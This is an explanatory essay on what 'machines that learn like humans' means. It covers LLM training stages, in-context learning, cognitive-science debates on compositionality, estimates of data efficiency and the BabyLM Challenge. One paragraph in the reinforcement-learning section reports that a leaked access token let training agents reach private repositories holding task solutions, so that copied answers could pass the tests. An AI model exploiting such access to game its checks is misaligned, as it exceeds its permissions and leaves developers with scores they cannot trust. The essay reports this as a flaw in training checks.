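# Machines that learn the way humans learn: what the phrase means and whether it marks a new stage of AI

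## How are today's AI systems trained, and when do they stop learning?

Some researchers want to build artificial intelligence (AI) that gains knowledge and skill the way a person does. People use the phrase "human-like learning" for several versions of this goal, including a machine that needs less data and one that keeps learning after its release. Each version is defined by comparison with current practice, in which developers train a system before putting it to use. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current models still cannot learn as humans do, despite their success with language and images.

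Most of the debate concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Weights, error and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long calculation. Text enters as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces a prediction. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters, and they hold whatever the model has learned. They start out random, and training adjusts them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

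A model with a single weight, w, can illustrate an adjustment. Suppose it predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w, which starts at 1. The training data contain one trip of 2 kilometres, with a fare of 6. One update runs as follows.

1. The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2.
2. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is (2 − 6)² = 16.
3. The slope of the error, meaning the rate at which it changes as w rises, is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign shows that a larger w would reduce the error.
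4. The new weight is the old one minus a small fraction of the slope. With a fraction of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8.

The prediction is now 3.6 and the error has fallen from 16 to 5.76. A second update moves w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07, and further updates bring w closer to 3, the correct price per kilometre. This procedure is called gradient descent ("gradient" is the general word for the slope when there are many weights). The small fraction is called the learning rate. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the first update would move w from 1 to 9 and raise the error to 144.

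A large network follows the same steps for all its weights at once. Backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the layers to find the slope for every weight. A language model predicts a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the error is small when the token that really came next had a high probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.39 if the model gave the right token a 25 per cent chance and 0.69 if it gave it 50 per cent.

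DeepSeek's settings illustrate how gradual this is. The learning rate for its largest model peaked at 0.0002, and each update averaged over a batch of up to 94.4 million tokens. At that batch size, one pass through the training text takes roughly 350,000 updates. DeepSeek trained most of the weights with Muon, a refined version of gradient descent, so the taxi arithmetic applies in principle but not exactly.

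The calculation finds w, but somebody has to supply the taxi trip, the measure of error and the learning rate.

### From raw text to a finished model

Developers seldom disclose how they assemble their training data, so the fullest accounts of current practice come from groups that publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of six models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, traces a smaller family from raw data to release. Companies with closed models may well differ in the details.

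Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts each next token in stretches of text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights after every batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that actually comes next.

People do choose the text, however. Ettinger and colleagues began their web collection with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam, adult content, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents, which automatic classifiers sorted into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their scores to predict which mixture would work best. The resulting mixture had a much larger share of science and software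 than the web does. In the final training text, 76 per cent of the tokens came from web pages, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and about 7 per cent from computer code. The rest came from mathematics and a small amount of Wikipedia.

The K2 Team used a similar method but added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which is generated by software for training, including worked solutions to mathematical and programming problems. The team left most of this text unchecked. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of correct work, and that an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 makes only one token wrong.

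Pretraining also needs monitoring, because the error sometimes rises sharply without much warning. During pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, the run went back to an earlier saved copy of the weights 40 times, and the largest rollback discarded 4,217 updates.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which uses the same next-token task but more selective data. In *K2-Horizon*, the model starts training at this stage on much longer documents and on records of software agents at work.

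The result is a base model, which is awkward to talk to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later phases of training, gives the example of a user who asks a base model for the capital of France and gets back a question about the capital of Germany. The model has continued the user's question as if it were part of a list of quiz questions, which are common on the web.

Developers deal with this by fine-tuning the model on examples. They collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, again by gradient descent. People can write these examples, but other models now produce many of them; those used for Olmo 3 include long synthetic chains of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues then use preference tuning, which adjusts the weights to favour the better answer in each of many pairs.

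In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, the attempt is scored, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. When the result can be checked, a simple program can do the scoring, either by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the model's code against a set of tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every task used in this part of the Mellum 2 models' training could be checked unambiguously, so the developers did not need a second model, which would make errors of its own, to judge the answers.

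The K2 Team's version shows how scores change a model's weights. The model makes 16 attempts at each reasoning problem. If 4 are right and score 1, and 12 are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.25. The method subtracts this average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores, which gives the right attempts a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these values. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, the method discards the group, because identical scores give it nothing to learn from. The team therefore dropped problems that the model already solved at least seven times in eight, and kept 7,500 of the hardest that remained.

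The choice of reward shapes how the model behaves. In the K2 Team's training on factual questions, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and an admission of not knowing 0.25. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right is above one in four. A different score for admitting ignorance would have made the model more or less likely to guess.

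Checks can also reward the wrong thing, because a program tests only what its programmer specified. The K2 Team found that an access token for its training environments also opened its private code repositories. Agents could find solutions to their tasks there, and a copied solution passes the same tests as an original one. Some rewards in this phase are not strictly checkable. The team used another language model to judge answers to mathematics and science problems that simple rules could not score, and DeepSeek does something similar for tasks that are hard to verify.

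Developers order these phases differently. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, goes through reinforcement learning before its final round of fine-tuning. The sequence takes weeks or months. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, including about nine days of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### What stays fixed after release

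When training ends, the developer saves the weights and puts the model into service, and the weights normally stay the same after that. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that praise or correction in a chat does not change them. It adds that fixed weights have an advantage, because if every user's feedback changed the model, people with bad intentions could quickly teach it to be racist.

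The knowledge in the weights therefore ends where the training data ends. In the Olmo 3 pretraining data, the web pages stop at the end of 2024 and the Wikipedia articles at March 2023.

Developers can train a model further and release a new version, and some customers can train one further on a small scale. Google, for example, lets users of its Vertex AI platform adapt Gemini through low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. But such training is a separate round, on collected examples, and a developer has to take care that new material does not displace old skills. Updating the weights continuously during use is not yet standard practice. DeepSeek mentions online learning, its term for something similar, as a paradigm for the future.

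A chatbot can often apply a correction during a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. If a user tells it that her firm's financial year begins in April, it will probably get the dates right for the rest of the conversation. This works because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and the input for each new reply includes the earlier conversation. Likewise, once w is fixed at 3 in the taxi model, a longer trip gives a higher fare without changing w.

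A model can adapt to instructions or examples in the current session without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, known as its context window. DeepSeek-V4 accepts one million tokens, about as much text as a shelf of novels. However, performance can fall well before the limit. The K2 Team tested its largest model, after the third stage of mid-training, on RULER, a set of exercises that includes finding facts hidden in long texts. The average score fell from about 98 per cent at 4,000 tokens to about 91 per cent at 128,000.

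When the user opens a new conversation, the context window starts afresh, and the detail about April is lost unless the system has saved it in external memory. This memory consists of notes, files or a database outside the model that the system can write to and read later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the program around a model that assembles its input and calls other tools. If the harness has saved a line about the financial year, it can copy that line into the next conversation's context window, and the model will again use the right dates. If it fails to retrieve the line, the model has to rely on its weights, which contain nothing about this firm. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

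When a system stops learning depends partly on how learning is defined. Dupoux and colleagues hold that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and Transformer's article likewise ties learning to a change in the weights. van Duijn and colleagues also speak of learning at the time of use, and think its role is growing. None of them disputes that a correction in a chat enters the context window, and sometimes the external memory, but doesn't change the weights.

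A new clerk in the same firm's accounts office would hear about April once, perhaps get it wrong once more, and then know it. She learns the rest of the job by watching a colleague, following instructions, trying things and noticing what goes wrong, often doing several of these in one morning. She will forget some of what she learns. Nobody prepares a dataset for her or decides in advance the order in which to watch, listen and try, and she does the work while she is learning it.

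## What do people mean by a machine that learns the way humans learn?

Researchers compared machines with human learners before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers could write a program that conversed like an adult in fifty years, if none of their work was wasted. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

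Part of that education would consist of rewards and punishments, much as in today's reinforcement learning. Turing thought these alone would be too slow, because each reward or punishment conveys very little information. His example was a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the words and was hit for every wrong guess. The machine therefore also needed a language in which the teacher could tell it things. Turing expected to try several designs of child machine, and he left open whether the design should be as simple as possible or contain a complete system of logic. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

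### The ingredients of human learning

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues trace the idea from Turing to the AI researcher Roger Schank, who hoped in 1972 for a program that would learn as a child does, without programmers to spoon-feed it. The paper, published in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017, argues that people learn quickly because they bring a great deal of knowledge to each new task. It therefore rejects the idea that the mind starts as a blank notebook.

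Lake and colleagues contrast two views of learning. One treats it as pattern recognition, which means finding features that predict a label or a reward. The other treats it as building a model of what produced the things the learner observes. The learner can then use that model to explain them, imagine alternatives and plan. Lake and colleagues think human learning is mainly model building, and they list what it depends on.

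Two of the ingredients appear in infancy. Intuitive physics is a baby's grasp of how objects behave. At two months or earlier, babies expect objects to keep existing, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. By about six months, they expect liquids to behave differently from solids. Intuitive psychology is the expectation that other people have goals and pursue them efficiently. It makes learning by watching much faster, because someone who sees an expert avoid an object can infer that it is dangerous without touching it.

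The remaining ingredients concern how people learn after that. People build causal models, which represent how things come about, and form new concepts from parts they already have, an ability called compositionality. A person who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can understand it as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, all familiar from scooters and motorcycles.

Finally, people learn to learn, meaning that practice on earlier tasks makes later ones easier. A machine version of this, usually called meta-learning, was already in use by 2017. Scientific American's *Machine Learning Gets a Bit More Humanlike* (2019) describes a method by the computer scientist Chelsea Finn and her colleagues. A network sees five pictures of dogs, each of a different breed, and takes a short test. The trainer then erases what the network has learned about dogs, but adjusts its starting weights so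 that it would have done better on the test. The trainer repeats this with cats, cars and hats. After many rounds, the network can learn about birds from just five pictures. Lake pointed out in the same article that such methods still needed a great deal of background training.

### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

Lake and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a machine had these ingredients, one of which uses handwritten characters from the world's alphabets. A person who has seen one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise someone else's version of it, write a new version, divide it into strokes and invent further letters in the same style. Neural networks of the time came close to human accuracy on handwritten digits, but the standard training set contained 6,000 images of each digit.

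With only one example of each new character, people made about 4 per cent errors. The best neural networks made 23 per cent after training on five other alphabets, and still made two to three times as many errors as people after training on thirty. A program that Lake had built with other colleagues, called Bayesian Program Learning, matched people after training on five alphabets, or about 150 characters. It represents a letter as a short set of instructions for moving a pen, and given a new letter, it searches for the instructions most likely to have produced it. However, its designers had supplied the idea of pen strokes, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn some of the structure that was built into the program. The result is good evidence that the right prior knowledge reduces the amount of data a machine needs, but it doesn't show how a machine should acquire that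 knowledge.

The other test is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, avoiding birds and bears, and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned Atari games by reinforcement learning from the pixels on the screen and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. On Frostbite, it played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10 per cent as much as a professional gamer who had played for about two.

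An improved version later reached 83 per cent, but slowly. It was barely better than random play after two hours, and had reached 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes, practised for at most twenty, and scored 7,810 and 6,710. The professional averaged 4,335, although that was over 30 sessions and each researcher's score came from a single good one.

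Human players needed less practice than DQN, and they could also switch to a new goal at once. Lake and colleagues list examples such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once or beating a friend by a small margin. DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals, and also for a change in the colours on the screen.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player arrives with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" accepts this and presents it as the point of the comparison. People never start from scratch, so a machine that is supposed to learn like them should not either. That answer is reasonable, but it means that hours of Frostbite play measure only how fast a learner picks up the game given what it already knows, and not how much experience it took to produce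 that learner.

### Should the knowledge be built in or learned?

Lake and colleagues were "agnostic" about where the ingredients come from. In a reply from DeepMind, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues accepted the list of ingredients but objected to the agnosticism because it allowed designers to write detailed knowledge into a machine by hand. They wanted what they called autonomy, meaning a machine should learn its own models of the world with as little human engineering as possible.

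They argued mainly that hand-building doesn't scale. Physics and psychology are favourable cases because designers can draw on mature sciences. Nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating, and a general learner would have to cope with both. They also applied the complaint about data to Bayesian Program Learning, which needed few alphabets partly because it relied on its designers' own "pretraining" from years of reading and writing.

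Botvinick and colleagues were also happy to build in some assumptions, though very general ones, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. They pointed to networks that could store a new example immediately in a memory separate from the weights. These networks were a clear exception to Lake and colleagues' description of learning in neural networks as the gradual adjustment of connections.

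The real disagreement between the two groups was about what gradient descent could find. Lake and colleagues doubted that it could find the ingredients from scratch in a network of fixed design, however much data the network was given. They argued that evolution had changed the structure of the brain as well, while in AI researchers still chose the structure. Botvinick and colleagues cited a network that could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, and that worked on faces without redesign. Lake and colleagues knew of this network but thought it sometimes generalised too broadly, in ways that people do not.

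Developers of large language models have mostly followed the route that Botvinick and colleagues preferred, relying on training rather than writing out theories of physics or of other minds. However, Dupoux and colleagues complain that current systems lack autonomy because their learning is "outsourced" to human experts.

### Recombining known parts

An older dispute is about compositionality. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) gives the example that anyone who understands "cats drink water" and "dogs like to play" will normally also understand "dogs drink water". This ability to recombine known parts is called systematicity. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked it and so could not be good models of the mind.

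Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a neural network on the same invented language. Some of its words stand for coloured circles: "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Other words are operations. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the sequences produced by the words on either side of it. A learner who understands these rules can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

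Twenty-five people studied 14 example instructions and then answered 10 new ones. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. A small transformer, the design that language models also use, scored 82.4 per cent overall and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers. It had about 1.4 million weights and had been trained on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. None of those tasks used the rules in the test. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it learned the new language in context.

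The network's score is close to the human one partly because Lake and Baroni put typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate at which people make them. They also chose the most systematic of ten training runs to analyse. When the network gave its most probable answers, it made no errors. A separate benchmark provides stronger evidence. In it, a network is trained on the word "jump" only by itself and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27 per cent of these wrong, and one trained by Lake and Baroni's method got 0.22 per cent wrong.

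The same method failed completely on benchmark tasks that needed longer outputs than those in training, and on tasks with certain new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that it works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. They also said that no child learns from such a stream of artificial grammars, although children may well improve at combining words through practice.

Critics think the claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn goes too far. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that they never denied that some network could be systematic. To refute them, a training method would have to produce systematicity reliably, and the paper presents several examples in which Lake and Baroni's network still fails. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) disputes the label "meta-learning". In Finn's method, the network learns each small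 task, and a second process improves its ability to do so. Lake and Baroni's network has only one level of learning, spread over a large collection of tasks, which the paper considers closer to pretraining. If this is correct, their experiment is better evidence of what a network can do with the right practice material than of how a child acquires the skill.

Other results are more favourable to the approach. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network given similar practice could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. The network also learned better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed, as people do in the same task. *Compositional-ARC* extends Lake and Baroni's method from language to spatial puzzles.

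Based on early tests with GPT-4, Lake and Baroni thought in 2023 that systematicity in large language models was at least an open question. That model is now old, but *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) still finds a difference between people and language models. People had no difficulty extending a pattern that depended only on linguistic form, whereas the models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones. The setting is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, and the models did generalise to some extent.

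### Five meanings

The Frostbite figures measure practice time, while the invented-language experiment tests what a learner can do with a rule once it has learned it. People use the phrase "learns the way humans learn" to mean at least five different things.

Some people mean a machine that needs little data. Researchers call this sample efficiency and measure it by the number of examples or hours of practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The measurement depends heavily on when the counting starts, as the argument over Frostbite showed.

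Others mean that it should continue to learn. In *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*, Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues (2022) want machines that keep improving with experience. Such a machine must gain new skills without losing old ones, recognise without being told which of its skills a situation requires, and work with limited memory and computing power. Their list also includes rapid adaptation to new situations, so this meaning overlaps with the previous one.

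For a third group, a machine learns like a person if it seeks out its own experience, unlike Turing's child machine, which depended mostly on its teacher. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler with a new toy, who may try things at random, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or daydream about what the toy could do. They use this example to argue that children choose what to learn and how.

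The phrase can also refer to the resulting knowledge. A person who has learned the video game Frostbite can play it for a different goal, and a person who knows the made-up words "dax" and "fep" can combine them. Strictly, a machine that generalises as people do would also make human mistakes, which is why Lake and Baroni trained their network to make some. People who want a useful machine presumably want the flexibility without the mistakes.

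Finally, some researchers mean that a machine should learn by the same mechanisms as the brain. Kudithipudi and colleagues discuss several candidates, including the growth of new neurons and the replay of recent activity during sleep. They treat these separately from the abilities they want machines to have, and mention other methods with no direct biological model, such as penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Lake and colleagues preferred to understand the mind's "software" before its "hardware". They noted that backpropagation seems to need signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, but thought the evidence was too weak to show whether the brain does something equivalent.

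### One filing rule, judged five ways

Suppose a manager tells an office assistant in March to file supplier contracts under their end date rather than the date they were signed. In April, a contract arrives that runs from January 2026 to December 2028. The assistant should file it under December 2028 without a reminder.

A familiar kind of assistant, a language model with fixed weights and a notes file, could save the rule in March and retrieve it in April.

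It needed only one sentence of data for this rule. But it could understand that sentence only because of its pretraining, which for DeepSeek's largest model used more than 30 trillion tokens. An adult clerk would also have needed years of earlier experience, though of a very different kind and amount.

A machine that saves a new rule as a note keeps its older skills, but whether it has continued to learn depends on whether a saved note counts as learning. A fairer test might be to give it several hundred such rules over a year, some of which replace earlier ones, and see whether it still applies the right one.

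It did not seek out the experience, because the manager volunteered the rule. It would have done so if it had noticed in February that the contracts were in an odd order, compared a few folders and asked about it.

Correctly filing a contract that ends in December 2028 is little evidence that the assistant's knowledge generalises. An amended contract, now extended to 2030, would be a better test. A clerk who realised that the firm wants to see which contracts will expire soon would file it under 2030. She would also leave the invoices where they were and ask what to do with a contract that has no end date. The assistant might do all of this or none of it, even if it filed the 2028 contract correctly.

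A machine that copies a sentence into a file and reads it back is not using the brain's mechanism for storing memories. People also keep notes, but those notes are not evidence of how their neurons work.

This assistant gets a mixture of verdicts, and other designs get different ones. The table describes five imaginary assistants.

| Assistant | Needs little data | Continues to learn | Seeks out experience | Generalises as people do | Uses the brain's mechanism |
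|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves each rule after one telling and applies it word for word, so it misfiles extended contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Understands the rule and its purpose at once, but forgets it when the conversation ends | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Retrains every night on thousands of examples chosen by staff, keeps its old skills and handles unusual contracts well | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
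| Tries folders and asks about hundreds of contracts, learns the rule for one supplier only and forgets it overnight | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copies the brain's way of changing connections, but needs thousands of chosen examples, learns only the cases it has seen and then stops learning | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The five meanings are independent in the sense that a "yes" in one column never guarantees a "yes" in another. For example, the second assistant needs little data but does not continue to learn, while the third continues to learn but needs a lot of data. A result about one meaning therefore does not settle the others.

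They can still affect one another in practice. An assistant that asks a well-chosen question may need fewer examples, and one that understands the purpose of a rule doesn't need a separate lesson for extended contracts. Lake and colleagues expected a machine that built causal models out of reusable parts both to learn new games faster and to cope better when the game changed.

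## How much more data do machines need than people?

Of the five meanings, people most often put a number on the need for little data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a typical estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

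### Counting words

Patel's human figure implies about 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, since 2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 is 210 million. The machine figure is harder to check because companies with closed models rarely publish the size of their training data. An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong lists some sizes that developers have published: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by 200 million gives ratios from about 75,000 to 200,000. A ratio of a million would need 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range but five times the largest figure listed.

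Estimates of how many words a person takes in can vary just as widely. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that a child overhears, which makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Patel's rate works out at nearly 12 million a year, although he also counts reading and the teenage years. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated page on a Wellesley College website, reaches 105 million words by the age of four. It assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day and calls the result "ludicrously high".

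| Words a person takes in | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million (by age 12, at 2 million a year) | 625,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 84 million (by age 12, at 7 million a year) | 180,000 | 480,000 |
| 105 million (by age 4, deliberately high) | 140,000 | 380,000 |
| 200 million (by adulthood, Patel's figure) | 75,000 | 200,000 |

Patel's ratio of a million is therefore possible, but only if the child hears few words or the training set is very large. Converting tokens into words would lower every ratio by roughly a quarter, because English text has about three words for every four tokens. None of these adjustments brings the ratio close to one.

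The ratio also depends on when the model was built. Llama 2, from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times the 100 million words that Warstadt and colleagues allow for a childhood. For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio is 400,000. It rose because developers used more text, not because models became twenty times worse at learning.

This points to a problem with the whole calculation. The ratio compares how much data each learner received, but sample efficiency depends on how much each needed. Developers keep training a model after its English is as good as a teenager's, and it also learns tax law, organic chemistry and several dozen programming languages, which is more than any teenager knows.

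Patel has an argument that partly avoids this problem. Even after pretraining, he writes, each further skill takes hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. He adds that a student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. His evidence for the number of experts comes mostly from the job advertisements of companies that sell training data, so it shows what developers pay for rather than the minimum a model needs. The number of attempts also varies. The K2 Team's method used groups of 16, which is still many more than a student makes.

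### Counting what a child sees

A word count leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who argue that current models cannot learn as humans do, gave a well-known estimate of the visual data a child takes in during a 2024 talk at Harvard. The LessWrong essay explains his calculation.

1. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second.
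2. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, so the total is about 1,150 terabytes.
3. A language model's training text, at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, comes to 20 terabytes.
4. The four-year-old has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model.

Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has taken in about 170 times as much data as the training set contains. The essay then changes several of those assumptions. Recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the essay assumes that the second eye adds only a fifth to the data from the first. These changes reduce the 12-year-old's total to around 300 terabytes. Training sets have also grown to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes, which brings the ratio down to about 4. It rises to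 15 if the text is measured by its information content, because ordinary text is predictable and can be compressed.

Patel counts the senses too, but in tokens, and puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received 400 times as much data as the person. Patel's count therefore gives a child several hundred times less data than a machine, while the other count gives a child several times more. The counts differ mainly because they use different units. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second, while the essay estimates that the eyes take in 12 million bits a second. Each of Patel's tokens would have to represent about 45,000 of those bits. That much compression may be reasonable when little changes in view, but nobody knows how much of the signal a child actually learns from.

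People born blind provide some evidence. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of sensory data, though he gives the figure from memory and calls the calculation controversial. Yet he points out that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although research has linked sight to faster learning.

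If a child can lose 99 per cent of the bits and still learn to talk and reason, the number of bits is a poor measure of useful experience. The senses may still matter, because a blind child handles objects, moves around, hears tone of voice and gets a response when she cries or speaks, and a model trained only on text has none of this experience. Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people who sign and read, because he thinks they take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because a deaf child in a signing family receives language all day through her eyes. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also have to count the images and video on which leading models train.

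### Training a model on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an open competition that began in 2023, tests what language models learn from about as many words as a child gets. In its Strict track, teams train a model on at most 100 million words, a rounded-up estimate of what a child gets by age 12. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

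For the first round, the organisers supplied the text. More than half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 per cent was intended or suitable for children. Film and television subtitles made up 31 per cent. Speech addressed to children made up only 5 per cent, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of it.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GLUE tests comprehension, for example by asking whether one sentence follows from another. A third test, MSGS, checks what a model has learned from ambiguous examples. In one exercise, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the". The test sentences contain only one of the two, to show whether the model has learned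 the grammatical category or just the word. A score of 1 means the model always goes by grammar, and −1 means it always goes by the surface feature.

Thirty-one teams took part in 2023. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won with ELC-BERT. The organisers compared ELC-BERT with Llama 2, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

| | ELC-BERT, 10 million words | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens |
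|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Comprehension (GLUE) | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| Preference for grammar over surface features (MSGS) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The best grammar score in the competition was about three points below the human one. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the models had made genuine grammatical generalisations and that human-level results were probably at most a few years away. Most of those 2 trillion tokens were therefore unnecessary for learning this kind of English grammar.

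However, the winner, ELC-BERT, had far more exposure to its words than a child does. It went through the 100-million-word collection more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total, and through the smaller collection over 2,000 times. The organisers also removed test questions containing words that were missing or very rare in the small training set. For the comprehension test, ELC-BERT received extra training on each task, while Llama 2 was given only examples in its input.

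In 2025 the organisers limited entries to about ten passes through the data to reduce repetition. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models still matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, though all remained below it, and below people, on comprehension. So the grammar result did not depend on hundreds of repetitions. But progress was slower, and no entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The baseline scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for the best new entry. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry beat the baseline by one point.

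The gap is larger in conversation. One of the prize-winning papers at the 2025 workshop tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

They also fail to acquire the ability that makes large models so adaptable, which is learning from instructions and examples in the input. The organisers hoped to use this in-context learning instead of extra training for each comprehension task, but found that models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. They cite research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. With present methods, then, the amount of text a child encounters is not enough for a model to learn something like the filing rule after being told it once.

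The latest BabyLM round is still under way. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and a workshop in Budapest in late October 2026.

### Does it help to teach a machine in a child's order?

Adults speak to small children in short sentences about familiar things, and schools teach addition before algebra. In the first BabyLM round, 13 of the 31 teams tried some version of this with their models, and most saw no consistent improvement. They sorted the training sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, or enlarged the model's vocabulary step by step. One team tested a range of these curricula against proper controls and won a prize for its negative result.

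Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but the best entries again did something else, such as changing the design of the network or the prediction task. The kind of language also seems to matter less than one might expect. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German. A participant in the 2024 round is more favourable, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some inspiration from the way people acquire language can help. This is compatible with the other results, since models can imitate many aspects of human learning besides the order of the lessons.

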